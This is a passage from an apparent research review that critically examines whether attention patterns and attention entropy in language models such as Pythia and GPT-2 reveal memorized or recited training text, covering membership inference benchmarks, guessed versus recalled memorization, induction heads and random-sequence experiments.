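| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
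| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.49 | – | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The baseline results do not fit the natural split. On mathematics problems, for example, the perplexity baseline reaches an AUC of 0.86, whereas loss scored 0.49, no better than chance, in Duan and colleagues' test. Model size does not explain the gap, since loss had the same AUC on their version of Pythia-6.9B. Their models were trained on a deduplicated Pile, but deduplication barely changes these baselines. He and colleagues also cut their texts to 32 words, which would normally make detection harder.

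The size of the mathematics set supports the same conclusion. The mathematics results from He and colleagues are all multiples of 1/89, which suggests that they tested 89 members instead of 1,000. A strict filter would leave few non-members to pair with those members, because the mathematics problems in the test set share an average of 73% of their seven-word sequences with the training data.

The baseline results therefore almost certainly come from one of the two 20% settings, though it is unclear from the results which one. If AttenMIA's results come from the same setting, its classifier could succeed by recognizing unusual text. If they come from the natural split, the comparison with the baselines is invalid, because the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

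The pattern across sources suggests that both used the same setting. With perturbation features, AttenMIA's AUC on the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, ranges from 0.66 on Pile-CC to 0.99 on GitHub and 1.00 on mathematics. Transitional features do worse on Pile-CC, at 0.56 to 0.59 depending on the model. The order of the seven sources, from easiest to hardest, is nearly the same for AttenMIA as for perplexity alone. On web pages, HackerNews and Wikipedia, transitional features are about as accurate as perplexity.

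Perturbation features still reach 0.71 to 0.73 on those three sources, clearly better than perplexity. This is the study's most promising evidence that attention holds information about membership beyond what the model's output provides. But a trained classifier could also beat perplexity by recognizing the remaining differences between the groups, so the result needs a bag-of-words baseline and a repeat on the natural split.

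### Deduplication

If AttenMIA detects the kind of memorization that leads to recitation, it should work less well when repeated text is removed from the training data. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as a model trained on the same data more times, and that deduplication reduced its success.

Zaree and colleagues tested AttenMIA on versions of Pythia trained on the deduplicated Pile. On GitHub and HackerNews, AUC changed by no more than 0.02 with transitional features and 0.01 with perturbation features. They conclude that deduplication does not adequately defend against their method. But one would also expect little change if the classifier mainly recognized differences between the texts, since those don't depend on the model.

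The result does not rule out a real effect of membership. If most of the tested members appeared only once in the original data, deduplication would hardly have changed how often the model was trained on them, and a trace left by a single occurrence would remain. Such a trace would have little to do with recitation, which mostly involves text that appears many times.

### The best of several hundred heads

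Zaree and colleagues compared how well attention and earlier signals separate text that was in the training data from text that was not. For each signal, they measured the Hellinger distance between the two groups, using GitHub text and Pythia-1.4B. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It was 0.51 to 0.56 for six earlier methods and 0.66 to 0.70 for AttenMIA's three consistency features.

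Each earlier method gives one score per text, but the AttenMIA figures are the highest found among all the heads. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each feature gives 368 distances to choose from. If these varied independently around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would typically be about 0.70, and nearly 60 would exceed 0.60. The typical head would then be no better than the earlier methods. This calculation is only a rough guide because heads are not independent. A fair comparison would choose the head on one set of texts and measure its distance on another.

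### Conflicting claims about perturbation

Zaree and colleagues predict that altering a text will change attention more for members than for non-members, since it makes a familiar text unfamiliar. They report this pattern in OPT-6.7B after dropping seven tokens from WikiMIA passages. Later in the paper, they claim the opposite, that attention shifts more for non-members because training embeds members more deeply in the model. They say that results from Pythia-1.4B on arXiv text confirm this.

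Both observations could be correct, because they come from different models, texts and measures. The first measure is the percentage change in divergence from uniform attention, and the second is the correlation between attention before and after the alteration. A head could keep the same general attention pattern while becoming much less concentrated. But if either a larger or a smaller shift can count as a sign of memorization, the perturbation results do not test the hypothesis. The classifier doesn't resolve the conflict, because it learns whichever direction separates the groups.

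Dropping tokens also affects the measurements directly. Removing seven tokens from a 32-token text lowers the maximum possible divergence by 0.25 nats, whether or not the model has memorized the text. The formula for the perturbation features compares rows position by position but does not specify how to align texts of different lengths, so the result also depends on how the researchers align them.

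Tests on the model's output do not settle the direction either. He et al. swapped or replaced words, or translated the text into another language and back. For WikiMIA passages tested on Pythia-6.9B, the resulting changes in output identified members no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51. He et al. suspect that changing whole tokens is too crude to reveal a small difference in robustness.

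### Ranking GPT-2's output

One experiment comes closer to testing recitation. Zaree and colleagues gave GPT-2 prefixes of 5 to 10 tokens from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and generated 14,000 continuations of 256 tokens each. They used ROUGE-L to measure how closely each continuation matched the source page. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. They also checked whether AttenMIA gave higher scores to the closer matches.

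The correlation between the AttenMIA score and ROUGE-L was 0.48. The best alternative, which combines perplexity with how well the text compresses, reached 0.32. The researchers calculated these correlations only on the 1,000 closest matches and the 1,000 poorest, and leaving out the 12,000 cases in between makes a correlation look stronger. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, 0.48 on the extremes would correspond to about 0.27 on the full set. The selection affects every method, so AttenMIA's lead over the alternatives is more informative than the 0.48.

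A close match also does not prove that GPT-2 trained on the source page. GPT-2 was trained on a different collection of web text, called WebText, and some pages are easy to continue without having seen them. The paper's two examples are an alphabetical list of countries and a standard website footer. GPT-2 may well have memorized both from other pages, but attention might also differ on such formulaic text for other reasons. The experiment has no matched control, such as a new list or template that GPT-2 could continue just as easily.

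### From membership to recitation

Models cannot recite most of the text in their training data. Stoehr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on paragraphs from its training data, and the model could recite only about 3% of them, although a perfect membership detector would flag them all. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Position*. They interpret the poor results of membership detectors on Pythia as a sign that most training sequences leave no detectable trace, and cite evidence that verbatim memorization requires considerable repetition.

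On WikiMIA, He and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B the first part of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. Continuations of members were not noticeably closer to the original than those of non-members. Although the model was smaller than those Zaree and colleagues tested on WikiMIA, the result suggests that AttenMIA's high accuracy there does not depend on the model being able to recite the members.

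A model can also recite part of a text that counts as a non-member. A program that was never in the training data may open with a standard licence that appears there thousands of times, and a model could recite the licence from its first few words. Duan and colleagues found that non-members from GitHub shared an average of 77% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. A benchmark would label the model's attention to the licence as non-member attention, even if the model was reciting the licence.

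The entropy gaps in Pythia and GPT-2-XL are between two sets of text from the same corpus, so membership cannot explain them. Results on membership therefore neither confirm nor contradict those gaps. If AttenMIA succeeded on the natural split of MIMIR and clearly outperformed a bag-of-words classifier, it would show that training on a text changes how a model attends to it. Linking that change to recitation would also require comparing members that the model can recite with equally predictable members that it cannot.

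## Attention patterns in recalled, guessed and repeated text

A model can pass the extraction test on a list of numbered drawing commands by continuing the numbers, without having stored the list, but it has no such shortcut for a paragraph of a news article. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier) calls these two kinds of recitation guessing and recall, and finds that each has its own pattern of attention. The patterns differ in layer and in distance from the current token, and average entropy captures neither. Attention can also sharpen when a model copies a phrase from earlier in the prompt, even if the phrase was never in its training data. Any sign of recitation therefore has to differ from the signs of ordinary copying and confidence.

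### Sorting attention maps with an image classifier

Dentan and colleagues tested Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on 64-token sequences from the Pile, some extractable at k = 32 and some not. For each sequence, every head produces a 64 by 64 map made up of its attention rows. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so it produces 1,440 maps per sequence.

To reduce this number, the researchers pooled the maps within each layer, keeping either the largest or the average weight across heads at each point. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other 39 give it 0, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is only 0.02. Neither version records which head produced the weight. The rows of a maximum-pooled map also no longer sum to 1, so attention entropy is not defined for them.

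The pooled maps were the input to a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network common in image recognition. A CNN slides filters over an image and responds to a local pattern wherever the pattern occurs. This suits attention maps because adding words before a repeated phrase moves the phrase's pattern without changing its shape.

The CNN sorted the maps into the classes of a given scheme. The researchers reasoned that a scheme would be easier to learn if its classes matched real differences in attention, so they compared 54 schemes. Every class had 4,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts, regardless of how common it was. They scored each class by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's texts that the CNN assigned to it). A scheme's score was the lowest F1 among its classes.

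One of the schemes, from Prashanth and colleagues, divides memorized sequences into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and the rest. With non-memorized text as a fourth class, the CNN's minimum F1 under this scheme was 64.7%. It did worst on "the rest", which it often confused with the other memorized classes.

The best scheme had three classes (non-memorized, guessed and recalled) and ranked first in all three models, with a minimum F1 of 89.0%. A memorized text counts as guessed if it follows a template or if the overlap between its prefix and suffix scores at least 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words. All other memorized text counts as recalled. Changing the 0.5 threshold improved the minimum F1 by at most 0.2 points.

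The improvement is only partly due to three classes being easier to tell apart than four. When Dentan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that chance was 0% and a perfect score was 100%, their scheme scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class scheme. The same calculation gives 53% for Prashanth and colleagues' scheme.

The published counts for the best scheme, converted to percentages, show which classes the CNN confused:

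| True class | Classified as non-memorized | Classified as guessed | Classified as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 89.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Guessed | 2.4% | 91.0% | 6.5% |
| Recalled | 4.3% | 6.9% | 88.8% |

The CNN rarely confused recalled text with non-memorized text. It separated the two much better than one would expect from the small gaps in mean entropy that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured, which suggests that most of the information is in the shape of the attention pattern.

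The CNN would do worse as a detector than the table suggests, because memorized text is rare outside a balanced test. It wrongly classed 10.2% of non-memorized texts as memorized. If 1% of texts were memorized, half of them guessed and half recalled, only about 9% of the texts it flagged would be memorized.

Accurate sorting also does not prove that the CNN detects memorization. Every token in a memorized suffix is the model's top prediction, while a non-memorized suffix contains at least one token that is not, so the CNN may partly detect how attention responds to an unexpected token. It does seem to do more than recognize code, since a scheme that divided memorized text into code and everything else scored only 75.6%.

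Dentan and colleagues also conclude that frequent duplication does not produce a distinct kind of memorization, because the two best schemes ignore the number of copies. Their results support a weaker claim, since a three-class scheme that divided memorized text at five copies still had a minimum F1 of 80.8%, far above the 33% expected by chance. Attention therefore varies with something related to duplication, even if shared wording separates the classes better. This may be because frequently copied passages are less often templates. The paper's two guessed examples have 2 and 5 copies, and its recalled example has 783.

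### Diagonals in lower layers and local attention in upper layers

To find where the classes differ, Dentan and colleagues analysed the CNNs they had trained on Pythia-12B. For each attention weight, they calculated how strongly increasing it would favour the correct class, using a form of gradient that discards negative contributions. They then subtracted the average result for the other two classes to remove features common to all texts, such as each token's attention to itself. They multiplied the remaining positive values by the actual attention weights, took the largest value across heads and averaged over texts.

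For guessed text, the most informative weights were in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36. These weights formed diagonal lines in the columns for the prefix, and layers 7 to 9 looked similar. A diagonal line appears when successive tokens attend to successive earlier tokens. If a phrase recurs after 20 tokens, for example, positions 40, 41 and 42 may attend to positions 20, 21 and 22. The lines therefore mark repetition between the prefix and the suffix. The paper's examples include a series of drawing commands that differ only in their numbers and a list of software libraries whose names begin with the same long path.

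The definition of the guessed class partly guarantees this result. The class consists largely of texts whose suffix repeats wording from the prefix, so a CNN can identify many of them by detecting repetition. The diagonals show that Pythia's attention follows the repetition, but a new text with the same structure might well produce the same diagonals.

For recalled text, the most informative weights were in the upper layers and peaked in the last one. They lay just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens just before it. Layers 31 to 35 showed the same pattern. Dentan and colleagues connect this pattern with the account in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, in which triggers in the prefix supply only some of a passage's tokens and the model infers the others from its general knowledge of language. On this reading, the model uses local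 attention in the last layers to infer those other tokens. Non-memorized text depended more on the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues suggest this could explain why bypassing attention in the top layers can reduce recitation with little other damage.

However, averaging makes local patterns easier to see than others. The previous token is always next to the diagonal, so attention to it adds up across thousands of texts. A trigger token might be at position 7 in one text and 21 in another, so attention to it would be spread thinly over the average map. The lack of a visible trigger pattern in recalled text is therefore weak evidence that attention to triggers is unimportant.

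Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that this method locates memorization indirectly. It identifies weights that help a CNN classify texts, but Pythia may not need those weights to recite. To test this, they suggest disrupting attention separately for guessed and recalled text. They also tested only one model family and did not examine the feed-forward layers.

### What an average entropy leaves out

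Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention weight, so different attention patterns can have the same entropy. For example, a head in layer 6 that attends to a matching word 20 tokens back and a head in layer 36 that attends to the preceding token have the same entropy if their attention weights are equally concentrated.

Averaging over layers can also hide changes. If the entropy of attention to recalled text were 0.3 nats lower in six upper layers and 0.3 nats higher in six middle layers, the model's mean entropy would not change.

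A memorized set also mixes guessed and recalled text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro took their Pythia sequences from the same public list as Dentan and colleagues, so both kinds probably contributed to the entropy gap of 0.13 in Pythia-2.8B. If half the set was guessed text with an entropy 0.26 lower than ordinary text, and the recalled half had the same entropy as ordinary text, the average gap would still be 0.13, but all of it would come from the guessed text. The mix could also differ between models or prompt lengths, which would change the gap even if attention to each kind of text stayed the same.

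Dentan and colleagues do not report attention entropy for either class, so each class's contribution to the gap is unknown. Calculating entropy separately by class and layer, before pooling the heads, would show whether recalled text contributes.

### Code and the rare-token head in GPT-Neo

The distinction between guessing and recall also offers another explanation for the head in GPT-Neo that attends to rare tokens. Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of the samples in the dataset Stoehr and colleagues used to find that head are code. Because code has a strict syntax, Dentan and colleagues interpret the importance of lower layers in GPT-Neo as a sign of simple dependencies between prefix and suffix, like those in guessed text. They think the head is unlikely to play the same role in every kind of memorization.

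The layer positions fit this interpretation. The GPT-Neo head is in the second of 12 layers, and the guessed pattern in Pythia-12B peaks in the sixth of 36, so both are about a sixth of the way through their models.

The share of code could explain why lower layers seemed important for recitation in GPT-Neo, but it does not explain why this head prefers rare tokens. A head that follows rare tokens keeps returning to the same few positions as the text continues, which produces vertical stripes in its attention map instead of diagonals. Stoehr and colleagues had also removed paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, so the most repetitive code was probably missing from their data. Heads that prefer rare words also exist in translation models trained on film subtitles, which contain no code. Repeating the gradient analysis on recalled prose alone would show whether the head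 still stands out.

### Copying a phrase from the prompt

Transformers have a well-studied mechanism for continuing repeated text, called an induction head. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes, when a prompt contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head predicts B.

Take the invented text "Zelda Okonkwo opened the meeting. After lunch, Zelda", and treat each word as one token. The model can predict "Okonkwo" in two steps:

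1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Okonkwo" attends to the preceding token and adds the information that this token was "Zelda".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zelda" looks for a position that follows an earlier "Zelda". It finds "Okonkwo", attends to it and makes it more likely as the next token.

The induction head's attention row may have very low entropy, and the model may be very confident, even if this name never appeared in its training data. The model learned the general procedure for copying during training.

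According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of induction heads in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads emerge abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the causal evidence is clearest in small models made only of attention layers. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but it still relies on matching a repeated sequence.

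Researchers usually test for induction heads with random tokens, so that memory of the training data can't affect the result. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a test that repeats a random sequence once and measures the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head counts as an induction head if this weight averages more than 0.3. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads on sequences with a total length of 128 tokens. A head that attended evenly to all available positions would score about 0.01.

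This behaviour produces the kind of diagonal line that Dentan and colleagues found in guessed text. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same alignment on random spans of 500 tokens, pairing each token in the later copy with the token one place after its match in the earlier copy. If the distance between copies is d, the head at position i attends to position i − d + 1, which traces a diagonal as i increases. When d is 2, as in "yes no yes no", the target is the preceding token. Copying at very short range could therefore resemble the local attention in recalled text, although the two might still be distinguishable by layer.

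Induction heads respond to repetition in ordinary sentences too. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences in which an item such as a country's name recurs. In Llama-2-7B, the induction heads attended strongly to the item the model was about to repeat, but not in control sentences.

As few as 14 induction heads could account for the whole gap in mean entropy that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured in GPT-2-XL, if each head's entropy fell by about 2 units when a text repeated itself. The drop would be smaller for heads that otherwise attend to a sink, because their attention is already concentrated.

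Copying could also explain part of their pruning results. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* cites evidence that the ability to copy is spread across nearly all heads. Pruning about half of a model's heads might therefore impair copying from the prompt and make guessed sequences fail the extraction test, even if the model had lost none of its stored text. Counting guessed and recalled sequences separately before and after pruning would show whether this happened.

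### Output entropy before and during recitation

Some text, such as common idioms, is easy to predict even when it repeats nothing in the prompt. Dentan and colleagues observed that the words of an idiom attend strongly to each other wherever the idiom occurs. Output entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so it can be used to check how easy a text is to predict.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, tracked output entropy through 10,000 sequences in Pythia models. They gave each model 32 tokens and let it continue by greedy decoding. When the continuation began, entropy dropped for memorized sequences and rose sharply for unmemorized ones, meaning those in which the model got no token right.

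Sorting the sequences by whether the model predicted correctly would produce a similar change at token 32 even in a model with no memory of the text, so the change does not by itself show that recitation starts there. Suppose half of all cut-off points come before an easy token, which the model predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half before a hard one, which it predicts correctly 30% of the time. Then 75% of the correct predictions would come from easy points, and about 88% of the wrong ones from hard points. The model's uncertainty would therefore appear to fall at the cut-off in the correct group and rise in the wrong group.

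Token frequency changed at the same point. In the models for which Chen and colleagues report figures, the first token of a memorized continuation appeared on average 40 to 110 million more times in the training data than the last token of the prompt, while the first token of an unmemorized continuation appeared about a billion fewer times. Output entropy was also already lower in the prompts of memorized sequences than in those of unmemorized ones. Both results suggest that the memorized sequences were easier text to begin with, though a model may also begin recalling a memorized passage before the prompt ends.

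Output entropy is also an imprecise detector of recitation. Chen and colleagues trained a separate transformer to predict which continuation tokens would match the training text, using features such as output entropy and the model's last-layer vectors. On 32-token continuations generated by Pythia-12B, it classified 81% of individual tokens correctly but only 6% of whole sequences. It did worst on highly memorized sequences, which are the most important to detect.

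Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found that output entropy was higher than usual over the five tokens just before a memorized span. Chen and colleagues found a drop, but they prompted the model with the opening of the memorized sequence, so it was already inside the passage when they measured it. The results are compatible, because a model can be uncertain about what to write next and then become confident once it has begun a familiar passage. A claim about entropy and recitation therefore has to specify the position as well as the kind of entropy. Neither study measured whether attention entropy changed at the same time.

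### A control for predictability

To separate recitation from easy text, researchers need to compare memorized text with non-memorized text that the model predicts just as confidently. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, Stoehr and colleagues, and Dentan and colleagues did not match their comparison texts this way.

Memorized text can be much more predictable than control text, though control text is partly predictable too. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that, after 10,000 training steps, Pythia's greedy decoding already reproduced more than 80% of the memorized material, almost double the figure for the control groups.

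Several kinds of text would help to separate memory, copying and confidence:

| Text | In the training data | Easy for a model that never saw it | Tested model is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled passage | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Guessed passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New text on a familiar template | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented phrase repeated in the prompt | No | Yes, in the second copy | Yes, in the second copy |
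| Ordinary new prose | No | No | Mostly not |

For guessed passages, the best control is new text on a similar template, such as a list of drawing commands with different labels. Researchers could let the model continue the new list by greedy decoding, then search the training data to make sure neither the list nor its continuation appears there. Every suffix token in both groups would then be the model's top prediction, which removes the difference in surprise. The texts should also match in length, first token, line breaks, word frequency, and the amount and distance of repetition. If attention still differed, memory would be a much more likely cause.

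Recalled passages are harder to match for confidence, because models are rarely so confident over long stretches of new prose unless it follows a template or repeats itself. Individual tokens are easier to match, because ordinary prose contains many that a model predicts with near certainty, such as the last part of a long word or "States" after "the United". Researchers could pair recalled and ordinary tokens with equal output entropy, then compare their attention rows from the same head at similar positions. The tokens in each pair would still be predictable for different reasons, so the comparison would need many kinds of predictable token.

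Memory is part of what makes a recalled passage predictable, so matching passages on the tested model's confidence can remove some of the effect of memory. If the attention difference disappeared after matching, this would only show that attention adds no information beyond the output. Memory might still have caused the difference by making the model more confident. Researchers could instead match passages on the output entropy of a second model of similar ability that was not trained on them, which would measure how easy the text is to predict without memory. A study would ideally report both kinds of matching, because they test different things.

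The strictest comparison keeps the text the same and changes the model. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same data, but add many repeats of a chosen set of passages to only one copy's training data. They would then test both copies on those passages, so differences in wording, length or repetition within the text could not explain a difference in attention. To rule out chance differences between the copies, they would add a second set of passages only to the other copy's training data. The attention difference should reverse on that second set.

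## Attention in models trained to memorize random sequences

When the tokens of a string are drawn independently at random, knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict the next one, so a model that continues the string correctly must have stored it. A second string drawn the same way but left out of training provides a control that natural text lacks, because it differs from the first only by chance and in being new to the model.

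Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, repeatedly trained several families of models on random strings of letters and found two phases in most of them. The models first learned which letters the string used and guessed among them, with output entropy at its maximum for that alphabet. They then memorized the tokens, and output entropy fell towards zero. Because the strings had no pattern, this fall reflects memorization rather than predictable text.

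Two studies of artificial sequences also examined attention. Neither measured attention entropy, but their attention maps give some grounds for predicting it.

### K-arity and the speed of memorization

A model can continue a memorized sequence only if the prefix identifies the sequence. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Rodrigo Álvarez Lucendo proposes that models memorize a sequence sooner when the prefix tokens needed to identify it are few and easy to find. The thesis builds on *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained on a mix of sequence types memorize the different types in separate bursts.

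K-arity is the number of prefix tokens needed jointly to fix the continuation. A dataset has K-arity K if, at every suffix position t, the next token follows with certainty from K prefix tokens and the value of t, and no smaller subset of those tokens is enough. In terms of conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty left once some facts are known,

H(next token | K prefix tokens, t) = 0.

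Take four sequences with a prefix of two letters, and two possible rules for the next token:

| Prefix | Next token, K = 1 | Next token, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a a | x | x |
| a b | x | y |
| b a | y | y |
| b b | y | x |

Under the K = 1 rule, the first letter determines the output, with "a" giving "x" and "b" giving "y". Under the K = 2 rule, either letter alone leaves "x" and "y" equally likely, so the model has to combine both letters.

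Álvarez Lucendo built larger datasets on this principle. Each sequence had a random prefix, and a randomly filled table gave the suffix token for every combination of the K deciding tokens and the position. Small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch learned to reproduce the suffixes exactly, first for K = 1, then for K = 2 and then for K = 3.

The order fits the hypothesis, but K also changes how much the model has to store. Suppose each set were the size of the thesis's main dataset, with 6,000 sequences, 100 possible tokens and 50 suffix positions. For K = 1, the table has at most 100 × 50 = 5,000 entries. For K = 2, there are 10,000 possible pairs at each position, and 6,000 random prefixes would cover about 4,500 of them, so the model must learn about 226,000 entries. For K = 3, the number is about 299,000. The thesis holds the vocabulary, the lengths and the number of sequences constant,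 but not the number of entries, so the K = 1 set could be the quickest to memorize just because it has far fewer of them.

Completing a K = 1 sequence is also not quite recitation, because a model that had learned the table could give the "correct" suffix for a random prefix it had never seen. In a set of that size, each table entry would apply to about 60 sequences.

Another experiment in the thesis keeps the information in the prefix constant at 240 bits and varies how many tokens carry it. Models memorized fastest when the prefix was 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, and slowest when it was 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 4. Álvarez Lucendo's explanation is that a token from a large vocabulary rarely occurs at the same place in two sequences, so one or two tokens identify the sequence. Rare words in natural text may identify a passage in the same way. But the 120-token prefix is also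 five times as long, and Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) show in *The emergence of sparse attention* that length alone can slow learning. Attention usually starts out nearly uniform, so in a longer sequence the one relevant token begins with a smaller weight and the model takes longer to learn to attend to it.

### Attention to the deciding tokens

To see whether models attend to the deciding tokens, Álvarez Lucendo trained one-layer transformers on a simpler version of the task, in which the same K prefix positions decided every suffix token. In a one-layer model, the deciding tokens can affect later predictions only through attention.

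For K = 1, attention concentrated on the deciding position, with a peak weight of about 0.60. For K = 2, it favoured both deciding positions, but the peak weight was only about 0.16. For K = 3, the map was noisy, and the model seemed to also use other tokens. If the remaining weight were spread evenly over a 50-token prefix, the K = 1 row would have an entropy of 2.23 nats (about 9 effective positions) and the K = 2 row 3.48 nats (about 32).

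Álvarez Lucendo attributes the decline to the weights in each row summing to 1, which leaves less weight for each deciding token when there are more of them. This limit applies to each head separately, and the thesis lists eight heads for its one-layer model. Two heads could each have put 0.60 on a different deciding token, and the limit does not explain why this didn't happen.

In a four-layer model, the first layer's attention also matched the rule built into the data. When one fixed prefix position mattered, attention formed a column there, and when the relevant position varied with t, the pattern also varied with t. The second layer showed no pattern as clear. Álvarez Lucendo warns against concluding that the first layer does all the identifying, because after one layer each position already holds information from others, so attention to a position no longer means attention to the token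 there. Álvarez Lucendo did not switch off any heads to test whether recall depended on these patterns.

### No effect in natural text

The effect of conditioning complexity disappeared in text from WikiText. Álvarez Lucendo selected one set of passages in which a token at a fixed prefix position was unique to each passage, and another set without such a token. The models memorized both at nearly the same rate. Neither translating the prefixes nor adding a unique identifier to the translations made much difference. Álvarez Lucendo also tested 100 passages on American politics with nine paraphrases of each, on the theory that shared meaning would make passages harder to tell apart. The models memorized these about as fast as 1,000 unrelated passages.

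Álvarez Lucendo acknowledges that two explanations remain open. Ordinary text may contain so many identifying cues that adding or removing one has no visible effect, or the hypothesis may not apply to natural language at all.

Attention on the natural passages looked diffuse, even when an identifier was available, but the maps are averages over all the training sequences. Like Dentan and colleagues' averaged maps, they would blur sharp attention to a cue whose position varies, so they cannot show that attention entropy was high on individual passages.

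### Heads that read fixed positions

Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 training sequences of 100 random bits each, which contained no language and followed no rule. Each sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, where k was its rank, so the tenth appeared a tenth as often as the first. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers and simpler models with one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network.

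Halfway through some runs, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model memorized some new sequences after seeing them once. They call this meta-memorization, meaning that by memorizing many sequences, the model had learned something that made the next ones easier to memorize.

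They looked for that reusable part in the attention maps of a one-layer model with 16 heads. The maps showed prominent vertical bars, which appear when a head keeps attending to the same one or few positions as the sequence goes on. One head's bars stayed at similar positions across ten different sequences.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the bars by what the feed-forward network needs. If a head reports on the same positions at every step, the network receives the same description of the sequence whether the model has read 60 bits or 90, and can recognize it in the same way each time. (This can only hold once the model has passed the positions in question, since a head cannot read ahead.)

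Other tests support this division of labour. The researchers gave the model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a linear classifier to identify each sequence from the attention output at a given position. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time from early in training, but its accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the feed-forward network's output instead. In a separate test, the researchers took a model that had forgotten its original sequences after the switch and restored its old feed-forward weights while keeping the new attention weights. The model then predicted the original sequences better than chance.

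Models with attention weights set to zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. Nguyen and colleagues describe such attention as homogenized, with no position-specific information. If this means every position received equal weight, the failure is easy to understand, because an even average over random bits gives the network little more than the proportion of ones. After 50 bits, there are only 51 possible proportions for 100,000 sequences. Mahdavi and colleagues' proof that uniform attention can be enough requires the averages to be distinct, which they are not here.

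Attention evidently has to treat positions differently, but it doesn't have to adapt to the text. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* that models with fixed random attention could still memorize random pairs.

### Retrieval among memories

Nguyen and colleagues propose that attention passes the identity of the sequence to a memory in the feed-forward layers, which finds the stored sequence and then uses the current position to predict the next bit. They express this in a simplified mathematical model. The heads combine the bits read so far into a short vector q. The memory holds a key φ for each stored sequence and retrieves sequence μ with probability

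π_μ = exp(η q·φ_μ) ÷ Σ_ν exp(η q·φ_ν),

where the sum runs over all stored sequences and η sets how sharply the memory chooses between them. The number of heads limits how much q can convey. In their view, this bottleneck explains why larger models memorize faster.

The formula is a softmax, like the one in an attention head, but it distributes weight over stored sequences instead of positions in the prompt. When the input matches a stored sequence, this distribution becomes concentrated. Attention entropy would not reflect the change, because the attention rows are computed before it happens. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also link recall to a saturated softmax in an associative memory, but they look for the saturation in the attention rows. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, it may occur in the feed-forward layers.

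### Predictions for attention entropy

The following predictions are inferences from the two studies and from the architecture, not results that either study reports.

A head that always attends to the same position has low entropy on every sequence, memorized or not. If its scores depended only on position, its attention rows would be identical for all sequences, and the entropy gap between memorized and new sequences would be zero. Its entropy would then be useless for detecting recitation, even though the model would need the head to recite.

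The same should hold on average for any head in a one-layer model. The model computes attention scores before the feed-forward network has retrieved anything, so the score between two positions depends only on their tokens and positions, not on whether the rest of the sequence was memorized. A head's entropy may vary with the particular bits, but new random sequences contain the same mixture of bits as memorized ones. Only a deeper model's attention could depend on whether a sequence was memorized, because its later heads receive the results of earlier retrieval.

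Models may even recall sequences better when their attention rows are spread out. A head that reads a single bit can pass on only that bit. Sixteen such heads, together with the current bit, would supply 17 bits, and each of the 100,000 sequences would still share those 17 bits with 0.8 others on average. A head with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 on three positions can pass on all three bits, because each of the eight possible patterns gives a different weighted total. Its entropy is 0.96 nats, compared with zero for a head that reads a single bit.

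K-arity doesn't determine attention entropy either. When two tokens determine the continuation, one head can split its weight equally between them, with an entropy of ln 2 (0.69 nats), or two heads can attend to one token each, with an entropy of zero. Álvarez Lucendo's maps suggest that small models use something closer to the first solution, and that entropy rises with K.

If so, recited text could still show lower attention entropy than other text. Models might memorize sequences with a single clear cue first, and attention might be sharpest on those sequences. A set of memorized texts would then contain a higher proportion of them than a random sample of the training data. The low entropy would reflect how easy the texts are to identify, so a new text with an equally clear cue might produce it too. The null result on WikiText gives little reason to expect a large effect of this kind in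 ordinary prose.

### From random sequences to pretrained models

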